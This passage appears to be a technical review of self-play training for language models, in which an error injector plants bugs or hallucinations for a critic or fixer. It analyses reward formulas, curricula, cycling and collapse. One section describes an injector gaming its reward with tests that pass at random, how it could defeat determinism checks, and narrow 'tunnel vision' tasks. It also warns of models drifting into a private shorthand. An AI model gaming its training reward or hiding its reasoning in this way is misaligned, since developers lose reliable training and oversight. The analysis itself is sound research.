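In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write programming tasks and to solve them. For each task, the problem writer receives 1 minus the solve rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Several error games have since adapted this reward. HSP uses the same form for hallucinations that pass its checks. SSR penalizes the injector when every repair fails, rather than giving it nothing, so both players do badly on an impossible bug.

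Giving the injector no reward when the critic's solve rate is zero also removes some false labels, along with the hardest real errors. If the critic accepts an altered line in every attempt, the alteration may be a very well hidden error or may not be an error at all, and the injector gets no reward in either case.

### The solve rate that the reward favours

SSR's reward for a confirmed bug is

−a, if the solve rate s is 0 or 1

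1 − (1 + a)s, otherwise

where a is 0.8. The formula gives its highest rewards just above zero, so it seems to favour bugs that the fixer almost never repairs. But the training program has to estimate the solve rate from a few attempts, typically eight, and a bug that is repaired 1% of the time will usually look impossible.

The best difficulty can be calculated from the published formula, although the paper does not give this closed form. Suppose the fixer repairs a bug with probability p and makes G attempts. At s = 1 the second line also gives −a, so it covers every result except s = 0. On average it gives 1 − (1 + a)p. With probability (1 − p)^G, however, all the attempts fail, and the injector receives −a where the second line would have given 1, a loss of 1 + a. Therefore

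expected reward = 1 − (1 + a)p − (1 + a)(1 − p)^G

At the maximum, the slope is zero, which means that G(1 − p)^(G−1) = 1, or

p = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1))

This is about 0.37 for four attempts and 0.26 for eight. Wei and colleagues put the best solve rate at around 0.2, which they read from a plot of the expected reward. The difference hardly matters because the curve is nearly flat there, as these values for SSR's settings show:

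| True solve rate | Reward if the rate were known exactly | Expected reward with eight attempts | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | −0.28 | 66% |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 43% |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 17% |
| 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 6% |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.4% |

A larger penalty a lowers the reward for bad bugs but does not change the best solve rate, because a does not appear in its formula. The best solve rate does depend on the number of attempts, and would be only 0.06 with 64 attempts. The difficulty the injector is trained toward therefore depends partly on how much computation the developer uses to measure its bugs.

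For HSP, a is zero and the critic makes ten attempts, so the expected reward of a hallucination that passes the checks is 1 − p − (1 − p)^10. It peaks at a detection rate of about 0.23. (If the program gave full reward for answers that the critic never flags, as HSP's ablation of its safeguards suggests, the peak would be at zero.)

A low target is more questionable for a critic than for a fixer, because a critic can more easily be right by luck. A critic's detection rate falls to 23% only if it leans towards accepting the error, and some of its few correct verdicts may be guesses. GRPO would strongly reinforce those guesses, since each correct verdict gets an advantage of +1.73 when two out of eight are correct.

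Other designs target different solve rates. The reward band in Anchored Self-Play favours bugs that the fixer repairs about half the time. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) trains a model to write and solve program-verification tasks. It considers a reward of 4p(1 − p), which also peaks at a solve rate of one half, but mainly rewards tasks that the solver gets right exactly once. With eight attempts, exactly one success is most likely at a solve rate of one in eight. At that rate, the solver would still fail every attempt on about a third of the tasks.

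In theory, a target success rate of one half suits GRPO, because attempts at the same problem then differ most often in outcome. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested this by replacing the reward in the *Absolute Zero* system with one that peaks at 50%. Validation accuracy fell by 2%. This is a small change in one system, but it does not support the idea that choosing the right target can improve training much.

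### Tasks that get harder during training

Injectors learn to set harder tasks. BugLab's and SPC's injectors both became harder for a fixed critic to beat, though SPC's gained little in its second round. The same happens when a model writes whole problems. Chae and colleagues collected 800 questions from different stages of training with the *Absolute Zero* system and gave them to the same two models. The models solved a smaller share of the later questions and wrote longer answers to them. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) also reports rising difficulty, in a game where one model writes search questions from a graph of known facts. The graph keeps the questions answerable, much as the original program guarantees that a planted bug has a repair.

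But rewarding the injector for errors of the right difficulty doesn't ensure that it can produce them. In HSP's test of its safeguards, the critic still caught the rewarded hallucinations in about 71% of its attempts, far above the target of 23%. When *SWE-growth* reran SSR, the fixer failed all four attempts on most of the bugs.

Tasks can also become harder without staying varied or realistic. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that problem writers soon settled on a few templates that earned the reward, at about the time that solvers stopped improving. In Anchored Self-Play, the injector's bugs became less like the reference bugs even as they became harder to repair.

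### A fixed injector in Hallucination Self-Play

Yang and colleagues compared their evolving injector with a fixed one, the base model without further training. They kept the amount of reinforcement learning the same, so that extra training could not explain the difference. The critic was based on Qwen3-4B, and the scores are macro-F1 averaged over the eleven collections in LLM-AggreFact.

| Injector | Supervised start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
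|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |
| Evolving | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

After one round, the two versions differ by half a point, which is less than the uncertainty from the small test set. The base model's hallucinations were about as useful in that round as those of an injector trained against the critic. But in the second round, the critic trained against the fixed injector got worse on all eleven collections, by as much as 21.8 points, and ended well below its supervised starting point.

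Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains over several rounds come from evolving the injector. Their result shows that a second round with the same injector can make the critic worse, but it doesn't show that easy errors were the cause. If the critic caught every error, GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from, and progress should stop rather than reverse. Something else about training in the second round must have made the critic worse.

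False labels may explain the collapse without an evolving injector. Their share would grow if the program kept only the answers that the critic sometimes missed, as it does in the full system. The critic could also have learned to recognise how the base model writes when told to hallucinate, which would not help on other texts. Or the run may have gone wrong, since there is only one run of each version. With the evolving injector, the rise from 83.8 to 84.4 is too small to show that the second round helped, so the case for an evolving injector rests mainly on the collapse of the alternative.

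A third version could have separated novelty from difficulty by using a different untrained model as the injector in the second round. That model's errors would have been new to the critic without being designed to fool it.

### Three ablations in Self-play SWE-RL

Wei and colleagues tested versions of their game with different parts removed. In the repair-only version, the model trained on bugs from earlier self-play runs, after a program had removed duplicates and bugs that the fixer could not solve. It did worse than full self-play. In the injection-only version, the model trained only to plant bugs, and its performance on the software benchmarks fell. Practice at planting bugs therefore cannot replace practice at repairing them, though it might still help when combined with it.

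The last ablation is the most relevant to the curriculum. The injector received +1 for any bug that passed the consistency checks and −1 for any that failed, regardless of how often the fixer succeeded, so it had no incentive to adjust the difficulty. Even so, the full reward had only a largely negligible advantage.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the solve rate is too weak and noisy a signal. It is a single number for a large edit, so it doesn't show which features of the edit made the bug too easy or too hard. It also varies by chance. A bug with a true solve rate of 10% gets a reward of −0.8 in 43% of cases, when every attempt fails, and about +0.78 in another 38%, when exactly one succeeds. Near the target solve rate, bugs of quite different difficulty get almost the same expected reward, so training barely favors one over another. Wei and colleagues also argue that bugs of the wrong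 difficulty waste computation but do no harm, like the problems in real data that are too easy or too hard.

An improving injector may provide a curriculum for a fixer whose tests are sound. This is less safe to assume for a critic, because SPC's second round failed, with the critic winning nearly every game, and because selecting for errors the critic misses may also select examples with false labels.

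SSR's injector kept changing without a reward for difficulty because the same model plants and repairs bugs, so every update from repairing them also changes the injector. A model that understands a project better may plant different and perhaps harder bugs. The prompts and checks also set a minimum difficulty, for example by requiring bugs in several files.

### Fresh tasks, harder tasks and practice at writing them

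Full self-play can beat training on a fixed set of tasks for at least three reasons: the model keeps getting new tasks, the tasks match its current ability, and it practises writing tasks as well as solving them. The available comparisons vary these factors in different combinations.

| Comparison | New tasks throughout | Reward for difficulty | Practice at writing tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
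| Yang and colleagues: evolving or fixed injector | Both | Evolving only | Neither critic | +0.5 points after one round, +10.8 after two |
| Wei and colleagues: self-play or repair only | Self-play only | Self-play only | Self-play only | Self-play better |
| Wei and colleagues: with or without the solve rate | Both | With only | Both | Almost no difference |
| Zhao and colleagues: problem writer trained or not | Both | Trained only | Trained only | +1.4 points |

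HSP uses separate models, so its critic cannot have benefited from practice at writing hallucinations. In SSR, self-play differs from repair-only training in all three respects (fresh tasks, practice at injecting, and the reward for difficulty), so that comparison cannot identify the cause of the benefit. The other SSR comparison changes only the reward for difficulty, which makes almost no difference. Together, the two SSR results suggest that the benefit comes mainly from fresh tasks or practice at injecting.

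The ablation in *Absolute Zero* suggests that fresh tasks matter more than rewarding the model for writing good ones. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only as a solver, it still wrote its own tasks as it changed, but it got no reward for their quality. It averaged 45.4% on coding and mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.8% when trained in both roles. In mathematics, solver-only training raised the score from 27.5% to 36.0%, and training in both roles raised it to 38.4%.

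*CompassPlay* repeats this comparison with a coding model. Before self-play, the model scored 46.6% on coding and 40.5% on mathematics. Training the solver alone raised these scores to 55.0% and 48.0%, and adding the reward for setting tasks of the right difficulty gave 56.9% and 47.7%. The solver-only version was run just once, so the 1.9-point gain on coding is uncertain. In both studies, though, most of the improvement remained without the difficulty reward.

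These findings are compatible with the collapse in HSP. When one model plays both roles, training the solver also changes the tasks. When the roles have separate weights, a frozen injector gives the critic the same kinds of error in every round. An injector may need to keep changing, but this may not require a precise reward for difficulty.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from training the problem writer than the coding studies do. A model writes optimisation problems as stories and then has to turn the stories back into mathematics and code. Without training for the problem writer, its average accuracy over the benchmarks fell from 81.6% to 75.1%. But the writer also has to produce the mathematical formulation and the code, so training it directly exercises the skills that the solver needs. This practice could explain the gain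 just as well as better-chosen difficulty could. Removing the store of earlier tasks lowered accuracy more, to 72.9%, so new tasks are not always worth more than old ones.

### Difficulty as a stand-in for usefulness

Two errors with the same solve rate can differ greatly in how useful they are for training. A fixer might succeed a quarter of the time on both a misuse of a common library function and a fault in one shop's unusual discount rule, but learning the library function would help it with far more programs. A reward based on the solve rate would be the same for both errors.

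The direct solution is to train on a task and measure the improvement. SOAR does this with groups of tasks, training a copy of the solver on each group and testing it on reference problems. *CompassPlay* describes a reimplementation of SOAR in which each step required 16 small training runs and 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours. CompassPlay's own method, which needs no such runs, completed 200 steps in 95 GPU-hours and reached higher accuracy. In theorem proving, it solved as many target theorems as training with a reward for difficulty, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. This suggests that solve rate is a rather poor guide to which tasks are worth practising, though nobody has yet shown the same for planted errors and a critic.

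A replay experiment would test whether the curriculum helps. A developer could save every labelled error from one self-play run and train two new critics on them, one in the original order and the other in shuffled order. Neither critic would practise planting errors. If the critic trained in shuffled order did as well, rising difficulty would not explain why self-play works.

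## Cycling and collapse in the training loop

Harder errors help only if training makes overall progress. An injector and a critic can each improve against the current opponent at every step and still cycle through the same strategies, because what works against the current opponent may fail against an earlier one. The loop can also collapse, so that the injector earns its reward from errors that don't help the critic learn. The theory of cycling comes mostly from work on image generators and competitive games. There appears to be no published measurement of cycling between a language-model injector and a critic, but several related training loops have collapsed.

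### A game with two kinds of error

Take again the injector that plants either an arithmetic slip or a misreading, and the critic that can check for only one of them. The injector plants a slip with probability 1/2 + x, and the critic checks the arithmetic with probability 1/2 + y. The critic catches the error if it checks for the right kind, which has the probability

(1/2 + x)(1/2 + y) + (1/2 − x)(1/2 − y) = 1/2 + 2xy

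At the equilibrium, x = y = 0. Suppose the critic earns one point for every error it catches, and the injector one point for every error the critic misses. The slope of the critic's average reward is then 2x, and the slope of the injector's is −2y. If both take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same moment, the new values are

x_new = x − 0.2y

y_new = y + 0.2x

Squaring and adding these gives 1.04 × (x² + y²), so each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.04, or about 1.02. If the injector starts with 60% slips and the critic checks evenly, the distance starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.5 after about 82 steps, when the swings are wide enough to reach probabilities of 0 and 1.

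By then, the two models have circled the equilibrium about two and a half times. The critic shifts towards checking arithmetic, the injector switches to misreadings, the critic shifts towards checking for those, and the injector returns to arithmetic errors. Each shift raises that model's reward against its current opponent, but over a full cycle the critic still catches only about half of the errors.

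A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it. With a step size of 0.01, the distance from the center takes about 8,000 steps to grow from 0.1 to 0.5.

A pull towards the middle can reverse it. If each player also moves back towards even odds with strength λ, the distance changes at each step by the factor

√((1 − 0.1λ)² + 0.04)

This is less than 1 when λ is greater than 0.202. The next table compares this remedy with two others. The optimistic update is the OGDA rule from APRM.

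| Training rule, with steps of 0.1 | Change in distance per step | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Both players move at once | +2.0% | Spirals outwards |
| Players take turns | No lasting change | Circles |
| Both move at once, with a pull of 0.5 | −2.9% | Spirals inwards |
| Both move at once, with optimistic updates | −2.1% | Spirals inwards |

The KL penalties in the error games work like this pull, except that they pull towards the starting model instead of the equilibrium. If the starting injector plants slips 80% of the time and the starting critic splits its checks evenly, training with a pull of 0.5 towards those rates settles at 52% slips and 57% arithmetic checks. The pull slightly biases the result, and a stronger pull would bias it more.

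### Generative adversarial networks and cyclic games

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces images or other data, and a discriminator, which is trained to tell them from real data. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) reduced this game to one adjustable number per player. They proved that when both players update at the same time, they move away from the equilibrium at any learning rate. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + h²f′(0)²), where h is the learning rate and f′(0) measures how strongly the players affect each other. When h times f′(0) is 0.2, the factor is about 1.02, the same as in the two-error game.

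When the players took turns, they circled the equilibrium without approaching it. In the two-error game, they also circle if each takes several steps per turn, and they spiral outwards if each takes more than ten. So freezing one player while the other trains, as HSP and APRM do, doesn't prevent cycling by itself.

Mescheder and colleagues also showed that a penalty on the discriminator alone makes their small game converge if the learning rate is low enough. The two-error game behaves the same way, although a pull on the critic alone has to be about twice as strong, just above 0.4. On large image collections, training remained stable with the penalty but soon collapsed to a few kinds of image without it.

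These results apply only loosely to games between error injectors and critics. A GAN's generator succeeds by matching real data, but most injectors have no such target. In the two-error game, the critic can't check both the arithmetic and the reading of the problem, but a large critic can learn to do both. Cycling is a danger mainly when learning one check makes the critic worse at another.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) formalize the distinction between transitive and cyclic games in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. In a transitive game, every player has a rating, and the difference between two players' ratings determines how well one does against the other. Beating the latest opponent then implies beating all the weaker ones before it, so self-play leads to steady improvement. In a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, a player's wins against some opponents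 are always balanced by losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in the class they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

Their theorem requires a symmetric game, in which both sides choose from the same strategies, so it doesn't cover an injector playing a critic. The two-error game becomes symmetric if it is played between teams, each with an injector and a critic, and the payoff is the difference between their injectors' win rates. If one team has the values x and y and the other x′ and y′, this difference is 2(x′y − xy′). Apart from a constant factor, this is the payoff of the disc game, Balduzzi and colleagues' standard example of a purely cyclic game.

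One proposed remedy is to train against a population of past players instead of the latest one. In two games about dividing limited resources, this clearly beat the final player from ordinary self-play. When the comparison included every player that self-play had produced, the gap narrowed in one game, and in the other self-play slightly outperformed two of the three population methods. Saving old versions may therefore provide much of the benefit. The proposal's measure of diversity counts only differences that matter against strong opponents, so an injector that found a hundred wordings for one easy error would not count as diverse.

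### How an injector can win without teaching

Even without cycling, a capable injector could stop the fixer from learning, as Wei and colleagues describe in an appendix to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. With eight attempts per bug, the injector in their system, SSR, receives the highest reward when the fixer succeeds about a quarter of the time. It can keep the solve rate at that level without giving the fixer a useful task.

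The simplest way for the generator to stop the fixer from learning is to add a test that passes at random a quarter of the time. The fixer can't improve its chances by writing better code, but training still reinforces whichever attempts happened to pass, so the updates are noise.

Obvious safeguards don't rule this out. If the same program must always get the same result, the injector can compute the random number from the text of the submitted code, so different repairs still get different results. If the original program has to pass, the test can make an exception for it. If the injector can't change the tests, it can put the random failure in the program and make the whole code base too confusing for the fixer to find it. Wei and colleagues present this as a theoretical weakness and add that a very capable injector might never find the strategy if it has no information about how it is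 trained.

An injector with less freedom could still concentrate on one narrow kind of difficulty, a strategy called tunnel vision. It could set longer and longer multiplications, or chain several tasks together so that the fixer must get every one right. If the fixer solves each task 80% of the time, a chain of six has a solve rate of 26%. When the fixer reaches 90% per task, a chain of 13 brings the solve rate back to about 25%, and at 95% a chain of 26 brings it to 26%. The solve rate would stay near 25%, as it would in an ideal curriculum, although every task exercises the same skill.

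In chess and Go, the rules are fixed and a program can beat a strong opponent only by playing better, so exploring the game as deeply as possible leads towards the skill the developers want. In SSR, the injector sets the task and gets the most reward when its opponent succeeds at a certain rate. The best strategy for getting that reward may have nothing to do with repairing real software.

Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers not to push this kind of self-play to its limit. They recommend basing the injector's tasks on large, varied collections of real code or documents, and keeping the injector close to the strategy its instructions describe. It can still learn to pass the checks and adjust the difficulty somewhat. They also warn against using self-play to improve natural language without continued training on human text, because two models that only need to understand each other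 could drift into a private shorthand. A critic that did so would fail at its purpose, since people have to read its explanations.

Another safeguard is to reward the injector for any valid bug, whatever the solve rate, so that it gains nothing from random failures or longer chains. In the team's ablation, the fixer did almost as well when the solve rate was removed from the reward.

Longer self-play can work if something else restrains the task writer. Bailey and colleagues ran their theorem-proving game for 200 rounds with a judge that scores the practice theorems. Their 7B model then solved more problems than a 671B model that had four attempts at each. A proof checker verifies every solution in that game, so random success isn't possible.

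### Four ways the loop fails

Training can stall for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided victory | Nearly all attempts on an error succeed, or nearly all fail | Use an older opponent, or freeze the winner while the loser trains |
| Narrowing of error types | New errors break the same few rules in different words | Penalise repetition across rounds; add an entropy bonus or a KL penalty |
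| Invalid errors | Training reward rises while accuracy on human-labelled work stalls or falls | Tighten the confirmation check before errors enter training |
| Forgetting | The current critic misses old errors that an earlier critic caught | Mix errors from earlier rounds and past injectors into training |

**One-sided victory.** A critic that nearly always wins gets little signal from GRPO. If 95% of its verdicts are right, only 34% of its groups of eight contain a wrong one. Yang and colleagues report that hallucinations from a newly trained injector provide little further learning signal after one round, so HSP trains the injector again.

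Retraining helps only if the injector has new kinds of errors to plant. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) describes a similar loop for models that handle images and text, with errors drawn from a fixed set of types. Its fixer could become strong enough to exhaust that set, so the paper suggests a richer one. Freezing the winner permanently is not a good solution either. When the paper's verifier stayed frozen, two benchmark averages fell by 1.7 and 1.2 points.

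Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs. Chae and colleagues measured this in the *Absolute Zero* system, where one model both writes tasks and solves them. Entropy fell throughout training, but more slowly when the model received no updates for writing tasks, probably just because it received fewer updates overall. Entropy also stayed higher for writing tasks than for solving them, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean the tasks have become uniform.

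Counting different words is a poor test for narrowing, since ordinary measures of vocabulary missed it in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the methods that questions require. A model translates each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and a second model measures how similar the programs are. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits therefore counts as a repeat of one about cars and wheels. A developer could similarly compare planted errors by the rule each one breaks.

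Self-play can continue after the injector has stopped producing real errors. Without its checks, for example, HSP's injector produced no genuine hallucinations in the sample that the team read. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better reward can make up for bad training tasks. The same model wrote Python programs and predicted their output. A gate admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The model's reward for predicting depended either on the true output or on how many of its 16 answers agreed.

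The next table shows each run's accuracy in percent. The small language is artificial, and every valid program in it has exactly one output. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | 71 | 61 |
| On | Agreement | 67, 67 | 63, 60 |
| Off | True output | 0.2, 0.6 | 50, 58 |
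| Off | Agreement | 0.2, 0.7 | 38, 18 |

Without the gate, all four Python runs collapsed, including those with a reward based on the true output. The training data had filled up with programs whose output varied each time they were executed, so there was no single true output to learn. Such programs can't exist in the small language, and there only the runs that rewarded agreement collapsed. This suggests that the developer of an error game should improve the confirmation check before adjusting the rewards.

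The failure can stay hidden for a while. In experiments with the agreement reward, Pu and colleagues let each failing program through with a fixed probability. At 5%, the gap between reward and true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the validation questions still looked normal. At 40%, accuracy on the trained task had broken down, but an average that included other tasks still looked close to its starting level.

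This kind of gate also offers some protection against the random tests in SSR's appendix. A test that passes 26% of the time gives the same result in both of two runs 62% of the time, but in all of ten runs only 5% of the time. The gate offers no protection if the injector computes the random number from the code, because repeated runs on the same code then give the same result.

**Forgetting.** APRM's critic also trains on errors from past injectors, but Juneja and colleagues did not test the game without those errors. Li and colleagues ran such a test in R-Diverse, where earlier questions make up 30% of the solver's training data. Without those questions, the solver's average math score fell from 52.6% to 51.2%. With them, the final solver answered 60.5% of a sample of first-round questions, compared with 55.0% for the solver trained in that round. *DACE* (2026), which trains an attacker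 and a defender for AI safety, also replays old attacks and found that later defenders resisted every saved attacker better than earlier defenders did.

Developers can also restart from the original weights each round and train on the examples from all rounds, as Kirchner's team did. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) did this for seven rounds to stop biases from building up. But its second player trained only once, after the last round, so the two players could not have fallen into a cycle of adapting to each other.

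### The evidence for cycling

The closest thing to a measurement of cycling comes from R-Zero, in which a challenger writes questions for a solver. R-Zero penalises the challenger for repeating itself within a batch, but not for repeating questions from earlier rounds. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each new question was equivalent to one of its three nearest predecessors, and the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the run. Meanwhile, the solver's average mathematics score fell from 49.1% after three rounds to 42.9% after five, almost back to the base model's 42.6%.

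R-Diverse adds a penalty for questions similar to those from any earlier round. Its share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and its solver was still improving after five rounds, when it scored 52.6%. Removing the penalty lowered the final score by 2.7 points, a larger drop than from removing the old questions from the solver's training.

Li and colleagues call R-Zero's failure "cross-iteration mode cycling", but a rising share of repeats doesn't establish cycling. A challenger that settles on one template and stays there would produce the same rise. Showing cycling would require evidence that a strategy disappeared and then returned because the opponent could no longer answer it. R-Zero also uses the solver's majority answer as the answer key, so false labels could have caused some of the decline.

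A developer could test for cycling by saving both models after every round and letting every injector play every critic. If the two-error game went through complete switches, the results might look like this (the figures are invented percentages of errors caught):

| Injector | Critic from round 1 | Critic from round 2 | Critic from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, mostly slips | 80 | 40 | 80 |
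| Round 2, mostly misreadings | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Round 3, mostly slips | 80 | 40 | 80 |

If each critic plays only the injector from its own round, it catches 80% of the injected errors every time and seems to be keeping up. The full table, which tests every critic against every injector, shows that the third critic is no better than the first.

Chen and colleagues published part of such a table for SPC. Critic 1 missed fewer errors than critic 0 against all three injectors, which suggests progress. The table leaves out critic 2, and the rise and fall in SPC's recall on human-labelled steps may only reflect how readily each critic reported errors. *FORK* (2026), which describes a game between an attacker and a guardrail, gives some reason to keep old opponents. An early attacker did better against one of the later guardrails than newer attackers did, though only on the training examples.

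Most published runs are too short to show whether cycling occurs. SPC had two rounds of self-play, HSP had three, and SSR stopped after 150 training steps. In the two-error game, if both players switch completely in each round, they return to where they started after two rounds, so a run of two or three rounds could contain at most one full cycle. With more than two kinds of error, a cycle could take longer.
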